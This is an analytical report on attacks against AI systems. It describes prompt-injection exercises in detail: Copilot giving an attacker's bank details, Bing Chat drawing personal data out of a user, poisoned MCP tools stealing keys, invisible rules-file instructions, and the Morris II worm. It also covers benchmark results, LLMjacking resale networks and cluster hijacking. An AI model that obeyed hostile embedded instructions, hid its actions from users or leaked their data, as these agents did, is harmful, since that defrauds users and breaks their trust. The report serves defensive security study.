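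Other reviews disagree about how well ATLAS covers agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found gaps in its coverage of content safety, attacks that combine media such as text and images, and coordination between agents. Three months later, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) listed the exploitation of trust between agents as one of ATLAS's strongest areas. MITRE's additions to ATLAS may explain some of the difference. The two reviews also used different criteria, and a catalogue can describe how a hostile prompt spreads from one agent to another without covering everything that can go wrong when agents share work.

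Cisco also objected that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. This is true in that no company has to follow ATLAS, but ATLAS does list mitigations. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* also points to a companion report, SAFE-AI, that connects ATLAS threats to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls.

For the resale attack, the most useful mappings concern defences, and they appear to contradict MITRE. In its entry for Cloud Service Hijacking, MITRE warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because attackers abuse legitimate features. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.004 Cloud Service Hijacking* lists an authorisation control from a widely used set of cloud-security requirements as a mitigation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, goes further. Its *Resource Hijacking* page includes a sub-technique AWS wrote for the abuse of models on Bedrock,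 its hosted-model service, with sample rules for which accounts may call which models and the names of the log events those calls produce.

Both views can be right. Tight permissions help if the stolen key belongs to an employee who never needed the model, but not if it belongs to an application that calls the model all day, because that application needs the access. The AWS page does show that ATT&CK's entry is too broad for some purposes. MITRE files stolen model access and hijacked email under one number, but detecting the first requires looking at model calls and detecting the second requires looking at outgoing messages.

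### Gaps, double counting and frequency

Comparing taxonomies can reveal attacks that one of them leaves out. A company that relies on that taxonomy alone may not plan for those attacks. For example, a team using only OWASP's list for agents might overlook the stolen key.

Counts that combine labels from different taxonomies will be misleading. Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a page from a personal project, maps the attack to six entries in CWE, MITRE's list of software weaknesses, but to a single technique in ATLAS. The same hostile email could therefore be reported as six weaknesses or as one technique. The totals mean very little until somebody chooses one unit, preferably the incident, and attaches every label to it.

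Comparing taxonomies cannot show how often an attack happens or how much it costs. *CORTEX* (2025) reports a criticism by Hamon and colleagues that ATLAS has a robust taxonomy but no way to rank risks or weight them by impact. Counting the techniques in an attack does not fill that gap. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of real attacks by people using AI onto ATT&CK and found patterns that challenge the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous. The email fraud needs only two techniques, but it could cost customers more than an elaborate intrusion that the company stops in time.

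OWASP's ranking does not measure frequency. Coker reports that prompt injection would fall outside OWASP's top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the order, whereas misinformation is among the leading entries by incidents but ranks seventh. OWASP's explanation for the low prompt injection count is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that attackers rarely attempt it, or that victims who paid a false invoice never learned that an assistant was involved.

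## What researchers have demonstrated on language-model applications

Incident databases contain few successful prompt injections, but researchers have staged many. Some researchers attack a real product to test whether a particular route works, and MITRE records these attacks as exercises. Others build a simulated workplace, run hundreds or thousands of attacks on an agent inside it, and count the successes.

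### False answers from a trusted assistant

The bank-details example comes from an exercise that Zenity carried out against Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. Copilot searches an employee's email, chat messages, calendar and files before it answers, including messages from strangers. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) and the copy of the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm*, the attack works roughly like this:

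1. The attacker guesses what an employee will ask. Only the general subject has to be right, and Microsoft's suggested prompts make common questions easy to predict.
2. The attacker sends the employee an email with a passage about a supplier's bank details that contains the attacker's own account number. The email also instructs Copilot to rely on this message alone and to format its reference in a particular way.
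3. Copilot adds the email to the documents it searches, whether or not the employee opens it.
4. The employee asks for the supplier's bank details. Copilot retrieves the email because it closely matches the question, and the model follows the instructions in it.
5. Copilot answers with the attacker's account number and cites what looks like a legitimate company file.

Copilot's references are supposed to make its answers credible, so an employee who only glanced at the false citation would have had less reason to doubt the number than if Copilot had cited nothing. Zenity counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and said that none of them stopped the attack. It also estimated that if Microsoft blocked the attack's wording, finding a replacement would take a few hours at most. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a pessimistic estimate.

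Zenity's demonstration ended when Copilot displayed the false answer, so it did not test how many employees would have sent the money. A company that phones its suppliers to confirm account details might have lost nothing. The method also works for other kinds of deception. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports that Zenity's researchers got Copilot to present a fake Microsoft login page that would have captured the victim's password. In a later demonstration covered by SecurityWeek, they got Google's Gemini to give an attacker's bank account details when the user asked for a customer's, which showed that the problem was not limited to Microsoft.

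In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues had earlier used an assistant to deceive its user throughout a conversation. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar where Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in web pages on their own computers, where the public would not come across them, and then chatted with Bing as if they were the victim.

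In one session, the "victim" asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the next day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. After getting the name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community. The link's address contained the name spelled backwards, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden instructions had told Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion but had not specified techniques or topics. In another session, Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and urged them to hurry.

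At the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed in a known jailbreak, but it did not filter the same kind of text when it came from a web page. The published conversations are good evidence of what the model would say. But they are samples, and the researchers played the victims themselves, so the conversations are poor evidence of how real journalists would have responded.

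An attacker can sometimes exploit users' trust in an assistant without tampering with it. In a 2024 exercise in the ATLAS catalogue, researchers found that ChatGPT recommended software packages that did not exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of the invented names and wait for programmers to install it. MITRE lists this under User Harm, but it fits the parent category awkwardly, because that category requires the attacker to abuse access to a victim system, and here the attacker only has to know which package names the assistant tends to invent.

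### Actions taken with the victim's permissions

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called an MCP server supplies an agent with outside tools and written descriptions of what each one does. The model reads each description in full, while the user usually sees a shortened version. The security company Invariant Labs put hostile instructions in the part that users don't see and tested them on Cursor, a popular coding agent. It published two experiments in *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

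In one demonstration, the tool only added two numbers, but its description included an instruction to read files containing credentials and pass their contents in a spare field. Cursor's agent followed the instruction and sent the user's private keys to the server that supplied the tool. Cursor had asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show the full contents of the field, so the call looked like an ordinary addition.

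The other experiment used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one with another bogus adding tool. The hostile tool's description contained a false technical reason for sending every email to a particular address. The agent then sent all emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the adding tool for this to work, because it reads all its tool descriptions together, and text in one tool's description can change how it uses another tool.

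These experiments differ in how close they come to external harm. Redirecting email immediately harms the sender, and perhaps the people the messages discuss. Stolen credentials do no harm until somebody uses them, possibly to enter systems unrelated to AI. Invariant also warned that a server could change a tool's harmless description after the user approved it, so checking the tool once at installation would not be enough.

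A confirmation box might stop an attack, depending on whether it shows the user what is about to happen and whether the user reads it. In June 2025, Backslash Security built an MCP tool that fetched web pages, and used a hostile page to get Cursor to propose a command that would send out the user's configuration files. Cursor asked before running the command, which might stop the attack, according to the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB.

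A coding assistant also gives attackers a way to reach people who have never used it. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in the comments of a software package to influence GitHub Copilot's suggestions. This worked, but the effect was much weaker inside larger applications. Copilot's method of choosing which code to read was secret, so they said more research was needed to tell whether the attack was feasible in practice.

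Two years later, the security company Pillar found a more dependable place for the instructions. Developers often give coding assistants a rules file, which contains standing instructions on style and good practice, and many download one written by someone else. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, explained how Pillar's researchers added instructions to such a file in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a model. When they then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it included a script from a site the attacker controlled and did not mention the script in its reply. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

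The victims would be visitors to the finished website. To reach them, the attacker needs a developer to adopt the file, the assistant to follow it and a reviewer to miss an unfamiliar script. Pillar demonstrated only the second step. It says millions of users are potentially at risk, but that figure reflects how many people use these assistants, not how many poisoned files were in circulation.

An assistant can also leak data by displaying its answer. In 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red showed that a hostile Google Doc could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answer with an image whose web address contained the user's conversation. When Bard displayed the image, it automatically requested that address, which sent the conversation to the attacker's script. According to MITRE, the request got past Google's restrictions on outside content because the script ran on a domain that Google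 owned.

Attackers can manipulate some business assistants through the forms that customers fill in. Zenity's researchers found hundreds of Salesforce installations that automatically passed incoming customer cases to Salesforce's AI, Einstein. According to SecurityWeek, they showed that a malicious case could get Einstein to change the email addresses on every case, so that messages between the company and its customers would pass through the attacker's server. Customers would have had no hostile email to notice, because the attacker had written to the company.

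### OpenClaw's open panels and poisoned skill

In January 2026, researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of publicly accessible control panels for the OpenClaw agent (then called Clawdbot and later Moltbot). Some panels required no login, and he showed that a common configuration error let an attacker bypass the login on others. According to MITRE, the credentials he found included keys for Anthropic's paid models, access tokens for Slack and Telegram, and the data needed to link a new device to a Signal account.

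A single panel could therefore give an attacker all three routes to external harm. The attacker could use the model keys to run up a bill, the agent's tools to read private files, and the messaging accounts to write to the owner's friends in the owner's name. O'Reilly listed impersonation among the things he could have done.

O'Reilly then tested the agent's supply chain. OpenClaw's users can add "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs, from a public registry called ClawdHub. He published a skill advertised as helping people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how the skill displayed a message saying that it had harmlessly hacked the user. A malicious version could have run other commands with the agent's privileges.

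MITRE reports that the skill had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but O'Reilly had written a script to inflate the counter. *OpenClaw’s 85,000 GitHub Stars Hide a Security Nightmare, Researchers Warn* reports only 16 executions in seven countries within eight hours, and some people may have run the skill more than once.

The number is small but still unusually informative, because most exercises involve no strangers. O'Reilly showed that within a working day, people installed an unknown author's code on an agent with access to their accounts. He didn't show how many would have installed it without the inflated counter.

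### Reaching a paid model's key

MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, so the application used it to turn each question into a short Python program, then ran the program and displayed the result. In January 2023, someone testing the application entered prompts that made GPT-3 write a different kind of program.

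According to the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB, the resulting code read the settings of the computer that hosted the application, including the key for MathGPT's paid access to GPT-3. An attacker could have used this key to exhaust MathGPT's budget for model calls. The tester also made the application unavailable.

The attack used direct prompt injection and needed no second user. It succeeded because MathGPT ran the model's code where that code could read the key. If the developer had kept the key on a separate machine, users could still have injected any prompt but could not have exposed the key this way. The tester did not run up a bill, so the exercise shows that the key was exposed but not what a thief would have done with it.

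In 2025, researchers at Lumia found another way to use somebody else's account. They extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. With a token, an attacker could impersonate the user to the service, read past conversations and interfere with future ones. This method requires much more access at the start, because the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer. Somebody in that position can usually steal a great deal without involving AI.

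### Attacks that copy themselves

Most of these attacks stop at the victim the attacker chose, but an assistant that reads and writes email can also spread an attack to others. Greshake and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a mock GPT-4 application that could read messages, search an address book and send email, using prepared content instead of real accounts. A malicious email got the model to send copies of the injection to other people, whose own assistants might then read it.

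Researchers developed the idea further in March 2024 with Morris II, a worm that targets AI assistants. They tested it on an assistant that stores incoming emails and retrieves relevant old ones to help draft replies. As MITRE describes the test, they sent the assistant an email that instructed the model to include sensitive information about the user in its reply and to repeat the instructions. The email stayed in the document store until a later request led the assistant to retrieve it. The assistant's reply then carried both the private data and the instructions to the next person.

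The worm can spread without anyone clicking on anything, but only if the assistant retrieves the hostile email, the model copies the instructions accurately, and the recipient uses an assistant with the same weakness. Suppose an infected assistant retrieves the email while writing 20 replies to different people, and one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant, so two replies reach a possible new host. Each infection then causes more than one new infection on average only if the model copies the instructions successfully more than half the time. Below that rate the outbreak dies out, although everyone it reached has still had private information exposed.

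The Morris II experiment showed that a malicious prompt can copy itself between AI assistants in a test system with the right design. How far it would spread between real companies depends on how many run similar assistants and whether a person reads each draft before it is sent. Someone who noticed strange instructions and another person's private details in a draft would probably not send it.

### Which flaws vendors fixed

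The table gives the response that researchers or MITRE reported for the main exercises. Products change often, so an attack listed without a fix may no longer work.

| Exercise | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Bing Chat as social engineer, 2023 | Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the GitHub domain that hosted a demonstration |
| MathGPT, 2023 | The developers replaced the key and filtered some prompts |
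| Bard conversation leak, 2023 | Google fixed it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot bank details, 2024 | Microsoft and Zenity were still working on mitigations when Zenity published |
| Rules File Backdoor, 2025 | GitHub added a warning about hidden characters in May 2025; Cursor held users responsible |
| Poisoned MCP tools, 2025 | Invariant proposed changes to clients and reported no fix |
| Gemini and Salesforce Einstein demonstrations | The vendors marked them "won't fix", according to Zenity |
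| OpenClaw panels and skill, 2026 | The maintainer began releasing fixes |

Most of these fixes removed one thing an attack needed. A new key locks out anyone who copied the old one, and a warning on GitHub helps a reviewer notice invisible text, but neither prevents a model from following visible hostile instructions. MITRE noted that Bard could still display images and that Google had not changed its rule on outside content, so Google had perhaps started to filter the data in image addresses. A fix of that kind can work well against the leak it was made for, but it will do little against an injection that sends the data out another way.

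### How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

The write-up of an exercise may not show whether the attack succeeded on the first attempt or the five-hundredth. Benchmarks address this by running many attacks under the same conditions. In a typical test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a user's inbox, and put hostile text in something it will read. They then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

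AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, established this design for agents that use tools. InjecAgent also separated attacks that cause direct harm from attacks that steal data. Neither benchmark covered coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, and neither required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

InjecAgent's original attacks now almost never work on newer models, but this doesn't show that the models can resist new attacks. *IterInject* (2026) tested an automated attacker that rewrites the hostile text after seeing how the agent responds. Success rose from near zero to between 33% and 90% on four models. On one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, the original direct-harm attacks failed every time, while the full method succeeded in 69% of cases after an average of fewer than three revisions.

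*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test with human attackers, a public competition that the researchers organised with several AI companies and two government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.

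In each scenario the agent was partway through a legitimate task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that it would read. In one, the text was a marketing email, and the participant tried to make an assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios an attack counted only if it passed two checks. A program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final reply concealed it. Requiring concealment makes the test stricter than most and closer to a real fraud, because a user who reads about the hidden instruction can often still prevent the loss.

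The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

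The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant has neither advantage. The test conditions did favor the participants, but the rates also understate what an attacker can do with a text that already works.

The 0.5% success rate counts every attempt, including the failures that came before a successful text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The few attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who buys or copies a successful text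 therefore starts with much better odds than 0.5%.

Success also depends on where the hostile text arrives. *LivePI* (2026) compared several channels and found that attacks through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat worked on every model. This suggests that part of the weakness lies in how the agent handles chat messages, which its developer could change without waiting for a better model.

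The measured rate of attack success also depends on the judging method. *INFUSE* (2026) has 40 tasks and covers models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. A language-model judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% under fixed rules. The attacks also made agents worse at their legitimate work. GPT-4o-mini's score on its assigned tasks, as rated by the language-model judge, fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, so users may get worse results even when the attacker gains nothing.

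These benchmarks mix attack goals inside the victim system with goals outside it, so a single success rate from any of them doesn't measure how often attacks cause external harm. A missed contract deadline is an external harm to the user, and a backdoor in a company's code may harm its customers. *LivePI* includes attacks that get the agent to run a hostile script, which gives the attacker control of a machine but may not hurt anyone else until the attacker uses it. *INFUSE* has a category for data theft, where the harm depends on whose data is taken and what happens to it.

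### From a success rate to a loss

Suppose a criminal sends the bank-details email to 1,000 companies, the assistant retrieves it for a relevant question at 300 of them, the model follows the instructions in 5% of those cases, and one employee in four then pays. The criminal can expect about four payments. These numbers are invented, and a benchmark could measure only the 5%. The other two rates depend on what employees ask and how carefully the company checks new account details. Halving any of the three rates would halve the expected number of payments.

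The calculation also assumes that someone sends the emails. The competition offered participants a $40,000 prize pool, and the security companies had products to sell. A criminal would compare the likely takings with those from an ordinary fake invoice, which doesn't require an assistant.

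## Incidents in which attackers stole computing power and model access

Theft of paid access to a language model shows up in cloud logs and itemised bills, so there is much better evidence of real attacks of this kind than of successful prompt injection.

### How LLMjacking works

Researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an attack in which the attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in its version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They then stole credentials for the owner's cloud account and used them to look for language models.

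A script then checked what the credentials could do at ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. On Bedrock, the attackers asked the model Claude for an answer with a maximum length of −1 tokens (the words or parts of words that providers charge for). The request was bound to fail, but an error about the invalid length meant that the account could use Claude. An "access denied" error would have meant that it could not.

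The last part was a reverse proxy, a server that sits between customers and the model. It takes a customer's request, attaches one of the stolen keys, and passes back the answer. Customers never see the keys, and the operator can replace one that stops working without telling anyone. Some requests carried the signature of an open-source program called OAI Reverse Proxy, so Sysdig's researchers inferred that the attackers planned to sell access. This evidence is circumstantial, since a group could run the same program without charging anyone.

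The attackers also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts and answers. Amazon's standard log shows that somebody called a model but not what they wrote, and the owner has to turn on fuller logging separately. OAI Reverse Proxy will not use an Amazon key with that logging on, for "privacy", according to Brucato, who cites its documentation. A victim can therefore have logs that prove the theft but contain almost nothing about what the thieves used the model for.

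### The bill, the income and the use

LLMjacking leaves the account holder with a bill, gives the seller an income, and gives the buyers a model to use as they like. The bill can be far larger than the seller's income. If 100 people each pay a seller $60 a month and each use $5,000 worth of model time, the seller takes in $6,000 while the account holders are charged $500,000. The buyers might use the model only to write stories, or one of them might use it to defraud a pensioner.

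The seller's income explains the theft, but it comes from the buyers, so it is not a further loss to the account holder. If a buyer uses the access to commit fraud, that is a separate external harm to someone who may have no connection with the account, and an investigator who looks only at the invoice will miss it.

### What a day of stolen access costs

The daily bill is a simple product:

cost per day = requests per day × tokens per request × price per token

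Brucato calculated a worst-case bill of $46,080 a day for an attacker's use of Claude 2.x. Amazon charged $0.008 for 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 for 1,000 tokens of output, and Brucato used the average, $0.016. An account could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each of Amazon's cloud regions, and Brucato assumed the attacker used four regions around the clock. That makes 2 million tokens a minute, or 2.88 billion a day. If each request used 2,000 tokens, the attacker would have to send 1.44 million requests a day, or about 17 a second.

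The figure assumes equal amounts of input and output, which probably makes it too high for ordinary conversation. A chatbot usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so input tends to be much larger than output. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost $27,648.

The calculation also needs a newer model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens; the average of the two prices is $15. The rate limits in the table are assumptions, because providers set different limits for different customers.

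| Case | Tokens per minute | Average price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.x, Sysdig's worst case | 2 million | $16.00 | $46,080 |
| Claude 2.x, nine-tenths input | 2 million | $9.60 | $27,648 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, equal input and output | 2 million | $15.00 | $43,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, nine-tenths input | 2 million | $7.00 | $20,160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, equal input and output, higher limit | 10 million | $15.00 | $216,000 |

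Opus 4.5 is far more capable than Claude 2.x, but its worst-case bill at the same rate limit is slightly lower. The rate limit affects the bill more than the change of model does, and large companies often negotiate high limits so that their applications keep working at busy times. At a given limit, the bill rises in proportion to the model's price. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence company, repeats an estimate of more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, which cost three times as much per token as Opus 4.5.

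All of these figures describe what an attacker could spend at full speed without being noticed. Sysdig, which sells products for detecting such attacks, did not claim that any customer had lost the amount it gave, but real bills have since exceeded it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a day. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which is also about 17 a second.

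The reported charges are plausible. If those 500,000 calls had cost $100,000, each would have cost 20 cents, enough to pay for about 13,000 tokens at Opus 4.5's average price. A request with a long document or several code files attached could use that many.

They are a poor guide to the typical theft, though. A company is more likely to call in Mandiant over a $100,000 bill than over a $300 one, so Mandiant's cases mostly leave out the smaller thefts. The loss may also be smaller than the charge. If the provider cancels the bill, it bears only the cost of running the model, which may be well below the list price. But Unit 42, the threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says victims have very little recourse to recover the money, so many of them probably pay.

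### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of a resale network comes from a Microsoft lawsuit. In late July 2024, the company discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. It sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

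Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The network worked much like the one Sysdig had inferred, and both used proxy software with the same name.

Users described the image they wanted in a program called de3u, which sent each request to the proxy. The proxy forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer. It showed users when the content filter had rejected a prompt, which, according to the complaint, helped the defendants work out how to get around the filter. The system could also strip out the hidden label that identified an image as AI-generated, which would have made the image harder to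 trace.

One stolen key therefore led to two different external harms. The customer lost control of an account it paid for, and the women and men in the sexual images, who had nothing to do with Azure, suffered what ATLAS would probably class as User Harm. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It reasonably withheld the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names to protect the people shown, but this prevents outsiders from checking the number of images or counting the victims.

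The complaint is strong evidence of how the scheme worked, because Microsoft runs the servers that received the requests. It is weaker on where the keys came from. Microsoft had evidence of systematic theft from several customers but did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys. Of the seven users Microsoft was suing, four had allegedly made sexual images of celebrities. The other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so some people who use stolen access evidently just want a free or cheap image generator.

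The complaint is also a poor source for the cost. Microsoft claimed a loss of "at least $5,000" within a year because the American computer-fraud law it was using requires a loss of that size. It said the real cost was well over that threshold but left the amount for trial. Somebody also emailed Microsoft's lawyers about a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a criminal enterprise that was potentially stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published the email as an example of the network's members starting to blame each other, and a sender trying to shift blame isn't a reliable source for those figures.

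In January 2025, a judge let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation, and Microsoft says this disrupted the group's ability to run its services. In response, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. The seizure targeted only one network, and the open-source proxy software remained easy to copy.

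### The resale market by 2026

By 2026 stolen access was routinely advertised and sold on monthly plans. Sysdig reported that an underground marketplace was selling it at scale. Unit 42 described "transfer stations", middlemen who sell credits for several companies' models at a fraction of the official price, often on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao. Many run on one of a few open-source programs that rotate keys, pass requests to the right model, and bill customers. In cases Unit 42 handled, attackers added an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them.

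Google's responders call the equivalent services "LLM mixers". According to Sugue, one of them shifted almost $1 million in model costs onto a single company while selling customers unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Google and Unit 42 may be describing the same victim, so the two sums should not be added.

At the Opus 4.5 average of $15 per million tokens, $60 pays for 4 million tokens. A seller who bought access at list price would lose money on every subscriber who used more than that, and an "unlimited" plan attracts heavy users. Theft is therefore a reasonable suspicion, though David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports only that Google "believes" Jet Night, the service with the $60 plan, runs on stolen keys. A seller could also cut costs by abusing free trials or secretly answering with a cheaper model, and Unit 42 warns that transfer stations' customers risk that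 substitution.

Attackers can now use a developer's account to create new keys, as well as using keys that careless programmers publish. They can also remove the account's spending limit and turn off its alerts. In several of Google's cases, the attackers switched on the cloud provider's language models, which the victim had never used. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

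These cases slightly stretch MITRE's definition of External Harms, which requires access to a victim's system. In most ATLAS cases, that system is an AI application that somebody built. A company that has never used a language model has only a cloud account with permission to start one, and the attacker creates the AI system as part of the theft. Such a company could receive a six-figure bill for AI even if it had decided that AI security was not its concern.

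Attackers also steal computing power from exposed servers. Some organisations run models on their own machines with programs such as Ollama and vLLM, and anyone on the internet can use a server that its owner has left open. Pillar Security traced a campaign it calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which attackers took over such servers and sold access through a commercial marketplace. GreyNoise had recorded people scanning for openings of this kind in the winter of 2025–26, and Pillar connected the scanning to sales. The owner may never see a large bill, because the thief uses electricity and computing time instead of metered tokens. Pillar warns that an attacker might also read other users' conversations or move on to internal systems, so an exposed server could do more harm than a stolen key with a low spending limit.

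To measure how quickly thieves find leaked keys, researchers at Stony Brook University hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages on eight public registries and did not advertise them (Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*). A bot tested one of the Amazon keys less than eight seconds after it appeared. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, and then somebody spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think traders had checked the keys and held them for resale until a buyer wanted them. A month without use after a leak is therefore not good evidence that nobody has the key.

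### What buyers do with the access

Most of the evidence suggests that buyers use the access for fairly ordinary purposes. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that requests rose tenfold in July 2024, and CyberInsider, summarising the same research, says that most of the prompts were for role-play. Many attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where the large AI companies restrict access. Unit 42 says that customers of transfer stations are often developers looking for a discount, though it warns that governments could also use the stations to train rival models on the answers.

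These descriptions are based on the prompts researchers managed to see, which may not be typical because at least one popular proxy avoids accounts with full logging. Someone planning a crime also has more reason than a role-player to avoid being recorded. Sysdig mentioned the possible "weaponization" of companies' models but left it out of its follow-up research. Almost nobody has traced a stolen key to a specific fraud or break-in against a third party.

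Amazon researchers set up decoy servers that looked like AI services, and in October and early November 2026 they watched criminals' agents send requests to them. According to Heaton, the agents in the largest campaign were stealing AI keys and using them to pay for the models that ran the agents, so each stolen key helped pay for the search for the next victim. In this campaign, the account holder's bill and the harm to other organisations were clearly part of one operation, although Amazon's observations don't establish how much the other organisations lost.

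*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC said attackers were cheaply combining agent frameworks, ready-made programs that let AI agents carry out intrusions, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (API keys are the kind of key that thieves resell.) The NCSC sees incidents across many sectors, so its warning is good evidence that resold access plays some part in attacks on other organisations. It didn't say what proportion of attackers used resold access and what proportion used open models. Attackers who run a free open model haven't stolen anybody's access, so their attacks would continue even if every reseller closed.

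### ShadowRay and hijacked AI clusters

Attackers can also take over the computers an organisation uses to train or run its models. Ray is an open-source program, developed by Anyscale, that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. It runs code that users submit as jobs. Ray did not require a password by default, so anyone who could reach a cluster's job interface over the internet could run code on the cluster.

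In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters in several industries. The attackers used many of them to mine cryptocurrency, a task well suited to the powerful processors in AI clusters. They could also read whatever the clusters had access to, including database passwords and credentials for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

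Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power involved might be worth almost a billion dollars. This widely repeated figure is the value of equipment that attackers might have reached, and the owners still had that equipment afterwards. The owners lost electricity, rented machine time and time on their own work, which would be worth much less. The stolen credentials could have led to larger losses for the owners' customers. Oligo had good evidence that attackers could take the credentials, but much less evidence of what anyone did with them later.

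In November 2025, Oligo described a second wave of attacks, ShadowRay 2.0, by a group using the name IronErn440. The group still mined cryptocurrency, limiting its processor use to about 60% to make owners less likely to notice. It also used Ray's own job-scheduling features to spread from machine to machine, and made hijacked clusters attack other exposed clusters. The group therefore used at least some victims' clusters to harm third parties, namely the owners of the other clusters.

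Oligo also found a tool for flooding other people's servers with connections, and suspected that the group was using it against rival mining operations. Finding the tool on a hijacked machine shows intent and ability, but a list of servers that went down would be better evidence of harm. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when the first campaign came to light. These were possible targets, and attackers certainly controlled fewer clusters than that.

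### Whether Ray's missing password was a vulnerability

In 2023 security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, listed as CVE-2023-48022, was that the job interface had no authentication. Anyscale disputed that this was a vulnerability, because Ray is meant to run the code people send it and its documentation told operators to keep it inside a tightly controlled network. In Anyscale's view, operators should use the network to control who can reach the cluster, and putting it on the open internet is a configuration mistake.

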